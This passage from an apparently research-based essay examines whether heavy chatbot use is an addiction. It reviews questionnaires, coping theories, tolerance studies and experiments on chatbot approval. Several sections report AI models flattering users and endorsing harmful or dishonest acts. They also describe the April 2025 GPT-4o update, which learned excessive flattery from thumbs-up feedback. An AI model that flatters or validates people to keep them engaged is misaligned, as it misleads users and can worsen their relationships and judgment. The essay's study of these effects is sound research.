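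Scoring adds to the problem, because a common rule classes people as addicted if they score at least 3 out of 5 on four of the six items. An enthusiastic chatbot user might score 4 for salience, tolerance and mood modification, 3 for withdrawal, and 1 for both relapse and conflict. The rule would class this user as addicted even though they have never failed to cut down and have suffered no harm at work.

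### Addicted to friends

In *Development of an Offline-Friend Addiction Questionnaire (O-FAQ)*, Satchell, Fido and colleagues (2020) took the usual methods to an absurd conclusion. They took items from four published social media scales and replaced references to Facebook or social media with "spending time with friends". They gave the 37 reworded items to 807 people recruited through British universities, who rated statements such as "I become irritable if I am unable to spend time with friends" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

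The lenient rule, which requires a 3 or more on at least 19 of the 37 items, classified 558 people (69%) as addicted to their friends. A 3 meant "neither agree nor disagree", so people could qualify without agreeing with anything. The strict rule, which requires a 3 or more on all 37 items, classified only five people (0.62%) as addicted from the same answers.

The questionnaire also passed the checks that researchers normally use to defend a new scale. Scores were stable over four weeks, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.86, and higher scores went with more time with friends and more risk-taking. Statistical analysis sorted the items into three groups. The largest had 20 items, mostly about thinking of friends and wanting to see them. Since the lenient rule requires only 19 items, a person could count as an addict on these alone, even after strongly disagreeing that they had ever lost sleep,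 work or a relationship because of friends.

A defender of chatbot scales could fairly object that the rewording test would also discredit questionnaires for real addictions. Replacing "alcohol" with "water" in a drinking questionnaire would make almost everyone seem dependent, but alcoholism would be no less real. However, clinicians can check an alcohol questionnaire against a diagnostic interview. Researchers have no equivalent check for chatbot scales because chatbot addiction has no agreed diagnosis.

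Even a fairly accurate questionnaire would overestimate how common a rare problem is. Suppose that 1% of users are addicted, and that a questionnaire identifies 90% of them but also wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. Among 1,000 users, it would flag 9 addicted people and 99 others. The measured rate would be 10.8% instead of 1%, and more than nine in ten of the people flagged would not be addicted.

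### Choice, illness and coping

In 2017 Daniel Kardefelt-Winther and colleagues proposed a stricter definition of behavioural addiction in the journal *Addiction*, aiming to avoid pathologising common behaviours. Under their definition, the behaviour must cause significant harm or distress that impairs a person's functioning and persists over time. A behaviour does not count if another disorder explains it better, if the person willingly chose it despite the risks, if it is intense but causes no significant impairment or distress, or if it is a way of coping. *Prevalence of Behavioral Addictions and Their Relationship With Stress and Anxiety*, a study of medical students in Saudi Arabia, uses a very similar definition.

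The first three exclusions are easy to defend. A mountaineer who risks frostbite every winter is not an addict, and neither is someone who spends a happy summer writing stories with a chatbot. The exclusion for coping is more doubtful. Many people start drinking heavily to cope with grief or anxiety, and psychiatrists still diagnose alcohol use disorder in those who lose control of their drinking. Excluding everyone who began by coping would leave out many of the people who most need help.

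Sceptics nevertheless have a good reason to emphasise coping, because it changes what needs treatment. According to Kardefelt-Winther's earlier *compensatory internet use theory*, people go online to make up for something missing from their offline lives. On this account, loneliness or distress comes first, and chatbot use is a response to it. Vasiliu makes the related point that, for internet use in general, current diagnostic methods often fail to distinguish a disorder in its own right from a side effect of depression, trauma or conflict with other people.

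Yao, Qi and colleagues (2025) applied the theory to chatbots in *Connecting self-esteem to problematic AI chatbot use*. They surveyed 563 users and found more problematic use among those with low self-esteem. Social anxiety, a wish to escape everyday life, and *flow* (the pleasure of being completely absorbed in something) statistically accounted for part of the link. The first two fit the theory well. Flow fits less well because its appeal comes from the activity itself, rather than from relief from something else. Yao and colleagues added it because the theory had neglected positive experiences. They surveyed people only once, so low self-esteem could be a result of problematic use as well as a cause.

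Other surveys suggest that loneliness affects chatbot use differently in different people. Ciriello, Gal and Turel (2026), in *Not a Silver Bullet for Loneliness*, surveyed 277 active users of AI companions. They treat intimacy as a main way of coping with loneliness, but one that varies with age and with how secure people feel in relationships. *Youth and emotional vulnerability predict chatbot appeal* fits the theory less well, because it found that neither loneliness nor anxiety about relationships was associated with how often people used chatbots or how much comfort they got from them. Both were associated with finding chatbots easier to deal with than people. Loneliness may therefore influence whom people prefer to confide in without making them heavy users, or it may matter only for the minority who use chatbots mainly for company. Studies that follow people over time can better show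 whether loneliness or heavy use comes first.

If distress drives heavy chatbot use, treating the distress should reduce the use, even if nobody mentions chatbots. Researchers could test this by recruiting depressed or lonely people who use chatbots heavily, randomly assigning half to start treatment now and half to wait three months, and comparing the two groups' use in app records. If use fell as the distress lifted, compensation would explain it well. If people felt much better but still broke their own limits every night, the habit would no longer depend on the distress that started it. If compensation is the right explanation, taking the chatbot away without treating the distress should mostly make people switch to something else, such as games or television.

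An experiment on gaming shows how hard the results could be to interpret. In 2012 Doug Hyun Han and Perry Renshaw published a trial of 50 patients who had both major depression and a problem with online gaming. Over eight weeks, those who took the antidepressant bupropion became less depressed and played less than those who took a placebo, as the compensatory account predicts. But in the four weeks after treatment ended, their depression returned while their gaming stayed down. If depression had been causing the gaming, the gaming should have returned too. Bupropion also acts on dopamine and helps some smokers quit, so it may have directly reduced the urge to play. A trial of talking therapy, or of help with making friends, would be a clearer test for chatbots.

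### Replies from defenders of the label

People who defend the label "addiction" point first to failed attempts to stop, which enthusiasm does not explain. Some of the Reddit users in the "AI Genie" study described relapses. Shen and colleagues warn that if researchers dismiss such accounts, real problems may go undiagnosed. These accounts are good evidence against the claim that chatbot addiction never happens, but weaker evidence against the claim that most heavy use is something else, because the study selected people who already thought they had a problem.

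Survey figures on failed attempts to cut down are also hard to interpret. In the Zimbabwean student survey that Vasiliu cites, 65.8% reported failing to reduce their use of AI. If that is a share of the whole sample, failure to cut down was twice as common as the "addictive patterns" it is supposed to indicate. Some of these students had probably lost control, but others may have resolved to do without AI and changed their minds when an essay was due, which is closer to breaking a diet than to addiction. Asking students how many times they had tried, and what happened each time, would help to distinguish the two groups.

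Defenders of this view also describe serious harm. In *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, Treuer and Incze (2026) describe a 30-year-old software developer with no psychiatric history who began confiding in a chatbot about her marriage. Over several months her use grew to several hours a day, often late at night. She slept badly, withdrew from other people and talked less to her husband. The chatbot's replies were so close to what she wished he would say that she came to believe he was secretly writing them. Her symptoms faded over some weeks with antipsychotic medication, better sleep, less chatbot use and psychotherapy.

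Treuer and Incze interpret the woman's growing chatbot use as resembling tolerance, and propose behavioural addiction as a framework for such cases. The harm was severe, but they don't describe her trying to stop and failing. Before the crisis she already had an unhappy marriage, a frequently ill two-year-old and a demanding job, so her early use fits the compensatory account closely. Treuer and Incze also acknowledge that a developing psychosis may lead people to seek out chatbots, rather than chatbot use leading to psychosis. Because she received all the treatments together, her recovery does not show which problem was the main one.

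Another reply is that gaming disorder was controversial too. In 2017 Espen Aarseth and more than two dozen other scholars urged the World Health Organization (WHO) to drop its proposed diagnosis. They argued, much as chatbot sceptics do now, that the research relied too heavily on criteria for substance use and gambling, and that a diagnosis could stigmatise healthy players. WHO member states adopted the diagnosis anyway in 2019.

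The precedent shows that a proposed addiction can be disputed early and recognised later, but many have never been recognised. Researchers have suggested addictions to studying and to Argentine tango, and *Craving as a transdiagnostic marker of addiction?* lists smartphone use and binge-watching among the activities whose status is still debated. Joël Billieux, who wrote the "AIholic" paper with two others, also publicly supported the gaming diagnosis. His position is consistent because the gaming diagnosis leaves out tolerance and mere preoccupation, two criteria that sceptics consider misleading.

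The two sides could therefore agree on a test in which clinicians interview heavy chatbot users with the gaming criteria, adapted for chatbots. The clinicians would also need to ask what else was wrong in each person's life when the heavy use began, and whether the use fell when that problem eased.

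## Does stronger validation attract people more, and does it spoil human company?

The supernormal-stimulus view makes two testable predictions, whether or not heavy chatbot use counts as an addiction. People should prefer a chatbot that approves of them more, and once they are used to it, they should find human company less satisfying. Three research teams, two of which share members, have tested parts of these predictions on nearly 9,000 people.

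### How much more chatbots approve than people do

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared 11 language models with human advisers, using three collections of messages. For each model, they calculated the share of endorsements among replies that clearly endorsed or clearly rejected what the user had done or planned to do.

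On 3,027 general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time. The models endorsed it about 87% of the time, if the paper's "48% higher" means percentage points. It appears to, because the paper labels each model with its difference from the human rate. The second dataset had 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a quarrel. Readers had judged all 2,000 writers to be at fault, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. The third had 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document, and the models endorsed 47% of them.

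The gap is large, but the method exaggerates it a little. Cheng and colleagues chose Reddit posts whose writers had been condemned by readers, so the human rate of endorsement was zero from the start. Many replies also took no clear side, so for a typical model only 885 of the 3,027 answers to general questions counted towards the rate.

A bigger limitation is that the human advisers were strangers on the internet. A close friend will often side with someone who complains about a sister-in-law, even if strangers on a forum would not. Cheng and colleagues show that chatbots approve more than strangers do, but the supernormal-stimulus view depends on chatbots approving more than friends do.

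Chatbots' replies can also seem warmer than those of trained crisis responders. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025), 556 people compared replies to descriptions of good and bad experiences. They rated the AI replies as more compassionate than the responders', and still preferred the AI replies when they knew which were which. But the participants were judging replies to somebody else, and a crisis responder's main job is to keep a caller safe, which does not always call for the warmest answer.

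### Approval compared with criticism

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments on how people react when a chatbot takes their side. In the first two, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. The approving chatbot there endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do.

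People rated the approving replies 9–15% higher in quality and trusted their source 6–9% more. They also rated themselves about 13% more likely to come back with similar questions, a difference of 0.61 points on a seven-point scale in the live conversations. After those conversations, people who had talked to the approving chatbot felt 25% more in the right about the quarrel and were 10% less willing to make amends. Across the experiments, when participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

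In the first experiment, half of the replies had a warm, human tone and half had a neutral, machine-like one. Tone made no detectable difference to whether people wanted to return, but taking their side did. If this result holds more widely, the cue that brings people back is endorsement of what they did, and friendliness alone is not enough.

The second experiment fits the supernormal-stimulus view less well. Cheng and colleagues told half of the participants that a person had written the reply, although an AI had written all of them. The human label raised the intention to return by 0.67 points, and approval raised it by 0.96. If the two effects simply add up, people would prefer returning to an approving AI over a critical person by about 0.3 points, but they would prefer an approving person over an approving AI by 0.67. The same words made people more willing to return when they seemed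 to come from a person. Reply for reply, a chatbot's approval is therefore the weaker cue, and any advantage it has must come from the amount of approval it gives.

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) studied chatbots' approval of people's political opinions in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Hedrih (2026) describes the three experiments in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first, 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o. Three groups discussed gun control, one with a version that affirmed their views, one with a version that questioned their views, and one with the standard model. A control group talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment repeated this with 1,019 people and GPT-5, on abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third, with 1,183 people, used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini.

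Participants enjoyed the affirming chatbots more and chose them over the ones that disagreed. Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports that affirmation raised people's certainty by about 4 percentage points and the extremity of their views by 2.7, while disagreement reduced extremity by 2.3 points. The standard GPT-4o did not significantly change how extreme people's views were. A default chatbot may therefore flatter people less about politics than about personal conflicts, which would fit the finding from analyses of real conversations that sycophancy is most common in relationship advice.

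The third experiment separated validation from facts, which flattery usually combines. Some chatbots affirmed or disputed people's views using facts, while others did so without any. The affirming chatbot made people's views more extreme than the disagreeing one only when both supplied facts, but enjoyment depended on validation. This is fairly good evidence that people like approval for its own sake, apart from any information that comes with it. However, the experiment measured enjoyment during only one short conversation, and the effect on opinions, which is more worrying for politics, has little to do with that enjoyment.

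Participants also saw the affirming chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeing ones as highly biased. Cheng and colleagues similarly found that people called an approving chatbot "objective" or "fair" when it had merely echoed them. Part of the appeal may therefore come from mistaking agreement for an impartial judgment. People who believe an impartial chatbot has found them in the right have good reason to be pleased, and might be less pleased to learn that it finds nearly everyone in the right. This part of the appeal would depend on an inference, unlike an oystercatcher's response to a plaster egg.

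People can recognise flattery when a researcher asks about it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots as far more sycophantic than restrained ones. A randomly chosen rating of a highly sycophantic chatbot would be higher than one of a restrained chatbot about 19 times in 20. But a person can notice that a chatbot is gushing and still think its verdict is correct.

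Both sets of experiments mostly compared approval with disapproval, so they offer limited evidence about supernormal stimuli. People can prefer praise to criticism without preferring exaggerated praise to ordinary praise. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral chatbot for comparison because they found that people often read neutral replies as approval. They also measured what people intended to do after a brief exchange rather than what they later did, a limit that Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* also points out.

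### Approval compared with neutrality

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) built a neutral chatbot. Language models tend to approve by default, so an instruction to be neutral would not have been enough. Instead, GPT-4o wrote each reply as usual, and a second pass removed any validating language. They compared this chatbot with one told to agree with the user and, in two of their five studies, with one that challenged the user's reasoning. All three had the same instructions on tone and style.

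Ibrahim and colleagues report most results as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

They first asked 228 people what they would want from a conversation about a personal problem. People wanted emotional support (d = 0.77) and recognition of their strengths (d = 0.64) more from someone close to them than from an AI, but wanted practical information equally from both. Then 391 others discussed a problem with either the approving or the neutral chatbot. Those who used the approving one reported more emotional support (d = 0.54) and more recognition (d = 0.73), but no more useful information. Approval therefore supplies what people say they want more from those close to them than from an AI. This is the strongest support so far for the claim that approval from a chatbot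 imitates a natural cue.

In a separate study, 500 people had three turns with each of the three chatbots, in random order and without labels, and picked the one they would most want to keep talking to. The approving chatbot was the choice of 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say its advice was the most useful. Those who chose the challenging chatbot more often praised its objectivity.

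People prefer approval to neutrality, at least at first. But 45% didn't choose the approving chatbot even when it was one message away, and some of them preferred an argument. Approval was popular but hardly irresistible. Three turns is also too few for people to tire of flattery or notice that it is constant.

### Three weeks with an approving chatbot

People can choose a supernormal stimulus over a natural one once without any lasting loss of interest in the natural one. Ibrahim and colleagues first looked for such a loss after a single conversation. They asked 592 people to name someone they would normally consult about a problem, had them discuss the problem with a chatbot, and asked how they expected a talk with that person to go. After the approving chatbot, people expected to need slightly more effort to make themselves understood (d = 0.18) and were more inclined to feel that they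 had already talked the problem through enough (d = 0.26). The second result gives the instant-availability view some support, because it suggests that comfort from a chatbot can leave people with less reason to contact their friends.

The longest study lasted three weeks and included 1,364 American adults, recruited to match the census by age, sex and ethnicity. The researchers randomly assigned them to the approving, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations of at least seven turns each, about situations such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations in which the user was doing something possibly unwise, so that approval could do harm. The table compares the approving chatbot with the neutral one.

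| Outcome | Approving compared with neutral | Size (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for asking friends and family, rather than the AI, for advice | 0.37 points smaller on a 7-point scale | 0.19 |
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | 5.51 against 5.70 out of 7 | 0.20 |
| How much better people understood them than the AI did, by their own rating | 0.13 points against 0.56 | 0.25 |
| Time spent with other people | No clear difference | 0.03 |
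| Feeling that other people understood them | No clear difference | 0.08 |

The fall in satisfaction is small, but it is the closest thing yet to evidence that approval spoils human company. In a random pair with one person from each group, the person with the approving chatbot would be less satisfied about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. People with the approving chatbot did not see less of their friends or feel less understood by them. The researchers preregistered satisfaction as an exploratory measure, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

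The comparison also has a gap, because Ibrahim and colleagues measured satisfaction in weekly surveys, but the group without a chatbot answered questions only at the beginning and end. The difference could therefore mean that the approving chatbot lowered satisfaction or that the neutral one raised it. The second explanation is plausible because the neutral chatbot presented several perspectives, while the approving one gave advice that was more self-centred and less considerate of others. Hearing the other person's side for three weeks might slightly improve a relationship.

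Ibrahim and colleagues think satisfaction fell because people compared their friends with a chatbot that understands them without effort. In their analysis, the narrowing gap between how understood people felt by the AI and by other people accounted for 41% of the fall, while feeling understood by the AI did not by itself account for it. But the gap depends partly on how understood people feel by their friends, which is close to how satisfied they are with those friends, so some of the 41% could come from measuring nearly the same thing twice. A rival explanation is that the approving chatbot makes people blame the other person more in a conflict, but one conversation with it did not have that effect in an extra experiment with 1,099 people.

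Two other details of the study complicate the link with compulsive use. The effects were not concentrated among people with weak social ties, which suggests that approval shifts most people slightly but does not explain why a few become strongly attached. Participants also earned a $10 bonus for finishing all twelve sessions, so their attendance does not show that they wanted to return. They felt more understood by the approving chatbot as the weeks passed, even though it kept no memory of earlier conversations, but nobody measured whether they would have come back unpaid or kept talking after they had meant to stop.

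### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI has unintentionally come closer than any academic team to testing whether approval makes people return to a chatbot. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it had made the chatbot too flattering.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The April update added a reward signal to the model's training, based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Together with other changes, including to memory, this weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. OpenAI believes that users' feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies, much as raters' choices do.

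Before the release, OpenAI gave the new model to a small share of users in an A/B test, which compares how people behave with two versions of a product. These users seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had no formal test for sycophancy and released the model because the numbers were favourable.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a fuller account in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI had tested several versions of ChatGPT. Users preferred the replies from one, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back every day when using it. The team responsible for ChatGPT's manner objected that HH was too inclined to prolong conversations and validate people in extravagant terms. Management still chose HH, which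 had the better figures.

Among the wider public, however, users complained at once that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one of them asked, as a joke, about opening a café that served soggy cereal, it replied that the idea "has potential". *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a post on OpenAI's own forum, objected to "absurd, unearned praise" and called it manipulation. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring an earlier version on Monday, which took about a day. Its first statement on the affair, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, admitted that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and described the replies as "overly supportive but disingenuous".

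Unlike the laboratory studies, the A/B test recorded what people did, not what they intended to do. If HH's users came back more often because it flattered them, approval increases use. But OpenAI has not published the size of the effect, and HH differed from the other candidates in more than flattery. Better memory, for instance, could also bring people back.

The backlash is just as hard to interpret. Many people found this degree of flattery repellent, which counts against the open-ended appetite for approval that Staddon's argument about supernormal stimuli would predict. It fits peak shift better, because peak shift predicts that a modest excess attracts people and a large one does not. Kirk and colleagues, who varied a chatbot's warmth in steps, likewise found that people preferred a moderate amount. Yet about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, so even 50,000 angry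 users would have been one in 10,000. People who complained may also have kept using it, and OpenAI did not report whether those who hated the update used ChatGPT any less.

Three explanations could account for why the model won the test and was then ridiculed. The people who complained may have been a different group from the contented majority. Users may also have tired of the flattery when every message earned the same praise. Publicity could have contributed too, since a user who has privately enjoyed praise for a business plan may enjoy it less after seeing the soggy cereal café receive the same encouragement. All three explanations imply that approval has limited appeal, but only the last two imply that its appeal fades for the same person.

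The limit may be quite high. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that the version OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, as Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, more or less conceded at the time, and hundreds of millions of people went on using it. When the less validating GPT-5 replaced it in August 2025, some users complained that the new model was cold. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI's managers evidently believed that being too cold could hurt a chatbot commercially, although they also faced stronger competitors by then.

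### Choosing between a chatbot and a person

None of these studies let people choose between a chatbot and a person. Ibrahim and colleagues asked whom people would turn to, but only chatbots were available.

Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, let people choose between human and AI empathy. In their first study, 152 people imagined 20 distressing events, such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died in his sleep. After each one, they chose a card from a pile marked "human" or one marked "AI" and read a sympathetic reply that really came from that source. They chose the human pile 57% of the time. Yet they rated the AI replies 0.89 points higher on a seven-point scale that covered, among other things, how comforted and validated they felt.

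Students made almost the same choices in a second study. In a third, the human replies came from crisis responders and other people whose replies had earned high ratings for empathy. The AI's lead in the ratings shrank to about 0.2 points, and the share of participants' choices that went to a human rose to 62%. A fourth study used troubles and successes from participants' own lives, and the replies arrived hours later. Across all four studies, participants chose a human 57% to 62% of the time, according to *The AI empathy paradox*, an article on the website of Michael Inzlicht, one of the three researchers.

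These results are stronger evidence against the supernormal-stimulus view than anything in the other experiments. In the first three studies, both kinds of reply came instantly, so neither had an advantage in availability, and people could learn from trial to trial which pile was more comforting. They still leaned towards the human pile, which was less comforting. There is also little sign of a distinct minority strongly drawn to the AI. In the second study, 16% of students chose it on most trials, but about 18% would have done so by chance if every student had the same slight preference for humans.

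The preference for people was modest, however, and the human option was only a short note from a stranger, with none of the history that makes a friend's sympathy worth having. The note was also written in advance about an imaginary bereavement, so people's choices reflected curiosity as much as a need for sympathy.

Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute describes an experiment in which researchers offered people an immediate reply from an AI or a later one from a person. Participants said they would wait "a substantial amount of time" for the person. British Friends of the Hebrew University's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* reports that some accepted a delay of days or weeks. This suggests that speed isn't all that matters, although a study participant probably needs a quick reply less than someone who has just had a quarrel.

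The closest thing to a long comparison is a two-week trial that assigned people to a companion instead of letting them choose. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes the trial, in which 296 first-term students texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend", or wrote a one-sentence diary entry each day. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The chatbot did no better than the diary. This is evidence against chatbots as a remedy for loneliness, but it doesn't show that people would avoid them, because a supernormal stimulus can attract without providing the benefit of the real thing.

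To settle the matter, researchers would have to let people choose freely, over weeks, between a chatbot and a person who is available and willing to talk. They could recruit 1,200 participants and enough volunteers to answer messages at any hour. Each participant would keep the same two or three volunteers throughout, so that they could get to know each other a little. A third of the participants would also have an approving chatbot, a third would have a neutral one, and the rest would have only the volunteers. Every reply would arrive after two minutes, whether it came from a volunteer or a chatbot. If individual habits varied by about 25 percentage points, 400 participants in each group would be enough to detect a five-point difference in how often they turned to the chatbot.

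All 1,200 people would rate the same set of human-written replies at the beginning and end. If approval spoils human company, those ratings should fall furthest among people with the approving chatbot. Comparison with the volunteers-only group would show whether the ratings had really fallen or had merely risen less than the others. If approval is what attracts people, the approving chatbot should take more conversations away from the volunteers than the neutral one, and should still do so in the sixth week. If both chatbots took the same share, mostly when people had something embarrassing to discuss, the attraction would be privacy.

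## Do users develop tolerance?

Most experiments on chatbots' approval have lasted minutes, so they can't show whether users would tire of it within a month. Gull chicks lost interest even in their favourite model when ten Cate's group showed it to them often. Users who tire of a chatbot's approval might leave, or they might seek more of it because the old amount no longer works, as people dependent on alcohol or opioids do.

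### Three claims called tolerance

Writers on chatbots use "tolerance" to mean three different things. The first is habituation, where the same replies please the user less over time, so praise that delighted them in January goes unnoticed in March. The second is needing stronger replies to get the same effect, as when a user who was once satisfied with an encouraging friend asks the chatbot to play an adoring partner. The third is spending more hours on the app.

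Tolerance means that a weaker effect leads to a larger dose, as when a drinker needs four glasses to feel what two once did. With chatbots, either change can happen without the other. One user may get bored with flattery and delete the app, while another may use it more because they enjoy it more. Evidence of tolerance therefore has to link increased use to a weaker effect.

Hours are the easiest of these to measure, so researchers often use them as a proxy for the rest. *I can never be in a room alone*, a study of young adults and their smartphones, treats long screen time as evidence of tolerance. In the study, 48.9% of participants reported five to seven hours a day, but the researchers acknowledged that they had not measured any increase. The DSM-5's proposed criteria for gaming disorder also define tolerance by time, as a need to spend more and more of it playing, but its criteria for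 alcohol separate the amount a person drinks from the time they spend on drinking.

King, Herd and Delfabbro (2017), in *Tolerance in Internet gaming disorder*, tested the idea by asking 630 adult gamers open-ended questions, such as whether they had ever wanted to play for longer and why. Nobody described needing more time as such, not even the 20 who met the proposed criteria for the disorder. They wanted to beat harder opponents, collect rarer items or see the next part of the story. As their standards rose, the same achievements could satisfy them less. This resembles needing a larger dose of difficulty or status, which takes more hours to get. A teenager writing a long romance with a chatbot character might likewise stay up later because the plot has reached a crisis.

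However, people with gaming problems do report tolerance more often. *Validation of the DSM-5 internet gaming disorder framework for clinical diagnosis* found that 73 of 81 people with gaming disorder reported it, compared with 5 of 81 controls, but so did nearly a third of regular gamers (25 of 81). People may also report it for reasons unrelated to tolerance. In *Diagnostic Criteria for Problematic Internet Use among U.S. University Students*, 55.6% of those surveyed felt they needed increasing time online to be satisfied, but students in the focus groups attributed their growing use to easy access, including phones with unlimited data, which supports the instant-availability view. *A critical review of "Internet addiction" criteria with suggestions for the future* reports that the developers of one widely used scale dropped tolerance after finding little sign of it.

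### Growing hours among teenagers

In *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*, Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues report tolerance among young users of Character.AI. They searched the app's Reddit forum for words such as "addict", "obsess" and "attach", used a language model to pick out posts by writers aged 13 to 17, and checked the results by hand. One researcher then sorted the remaining 318 posts by Griffiths's six components of addiction.

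Two kinds of post counted as tolerance. In 13 posts, use had begun casually and become serious or time-consuming, and 5 posts described an increase in use. That is at most 18 posts (some may have been counted twice), or 5.7% of a sample that the researchers had selected for signs of addiction. By comparison, 60 posts expressed frustration at the writer's own use. The "AI Genie" study, which also drew on Reddit, similarly found few people who needed more time for the same effect.

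The posts quoted as examples of tolerance show heavy or growing use, but not that its effect had weakened. One teenager wrote, "My screen time in one week was 89 hours". That is an alarming figure, nearly 13 hours a day, but a single week's total can't show change over time. Another used the app occasionally until they became depressed, then used it every day. Their need for comfort had grown, but nothing suggests that each conversation gave them less of it. A third became so attached to one character that they talked to him daily, which suggests that his effect was getting stronger.

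Other posts describe a weaker effect that led to less use. In 17 of them, teenagers had left because new content filters made the replies dull. One former user who had spent more than ten hours a day on the app felt it had lost its spark. Six posts mentioned trying rival apps to recover the old experience. That is closer to seeking a stronger dose, but it followed a change in the product rather than in the user.

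*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) later analysed 3,930 posts from many forums, but it again selected posts for signs of over-reliance, so even this larger sample cannot show how often use escalates.

### An adjustable level of relationship-seeking

A better approach is to give people different doses and follow them for weeks. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* by varying how *relationship-seeking* a chatbot was, meaning how much it tried to build a bond with the user. A relationship-seeking chatbot might joke, express emotion, share something personal or claim to have had a similar experience, while a relationship-avoiding one is formal and impersonal.

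As a language model works, it represents text as long lists of numbers. Kirk and colleagues used thousands of paired replies, one relationship-seeking and one relationship-avoiding, to find a list that captures the difference between them. They called this list a steering vector. If h is the model's own list at one stage of its work and v is the steering vector, the altered list is

h + λv

The multiplier λ sets how much of the vector the researchers add to the model, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. At 0 the model behaves normally. At +1 they add one full copy, which makes every reply more relationship-seeking, and at −1 they subtract one. They used values of −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 and +1.

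Giving the model a written instruction to be friendly would have been simpler than steering it, but users can easily talk a chatbot out of such an instruction. When Kirk and colleagues simulated users who asked the chatbot to change its manner halfway through a conversation, models with written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

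The dial that makes the model friendlier also makes it more sycophantic. The model's score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% at −1.5 to 89% at +1.5. The trial therefore cannot separate the effects of friendliness from those of sycophancy.

The main trial enrolled 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the census. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each person one setting, a type of conversation (personal topics or debates about government policy), and a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations. Participants talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had only one session and answered further questions about a month later.

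### Changes in liking and wanting

The table compares the two relationship-seeking settings with the two relationship-avoiding ones. All the outcomes use scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Average difference | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | Gap shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (no clear difference) | Gap stayed about the same |
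| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 | Fell in all groups, faster with relationship-seeking |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Rose in all groups, slightly faster with relationship-seeking |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Compared at the end, allowing for answers at the start |

The shrinking gap in engagement is good evidence of habituation, but the effect is smaller than it first appears. Ratings of the relationship-seeking chatbots fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3 points by the twentieth, while ratings of the relationship-avoiding ones rose by 0.19 per session, or nearly 4 points. So more than half of the narrowing came from people growing to like the colder chatbots. General boredom with the study cannot explain the narrowing, because it would have lowered both sets of ratings.

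However, a change in standards might explain this. Each participant used only one version and may have gradually come to see it as normal, and so rated it closer to the middle of the scale. Researchers could check this by giving everyone the same unfamiliar chatbot on the last day. If people who had used the relationship-seeking versions rated it lower than the other participants did, their standards would have shifted.

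The results for feeling understood also conflict with those of Ibrahim and colleagues, whose participants felt increasingly understood by an approving chatbot over three weeks. People may tire of jokes and invented anecdotes faster than they tire of approval. If so, Kirk and colleagues observed people tiring of a chatty manner, and nobody has yet shown that they tire of validation itself.

The evidence on wanting is weaker than the evidence on liking. Kirk and colleagues' main measure was agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week", which they call *separation distress*. For three weeks, the statement referred to a break until Monday. Separation distress rose mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot permanently. People can feel sad that something is ending without having wanted it more each week, so the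 steady six-point difference between the groups is more informative than the rise.

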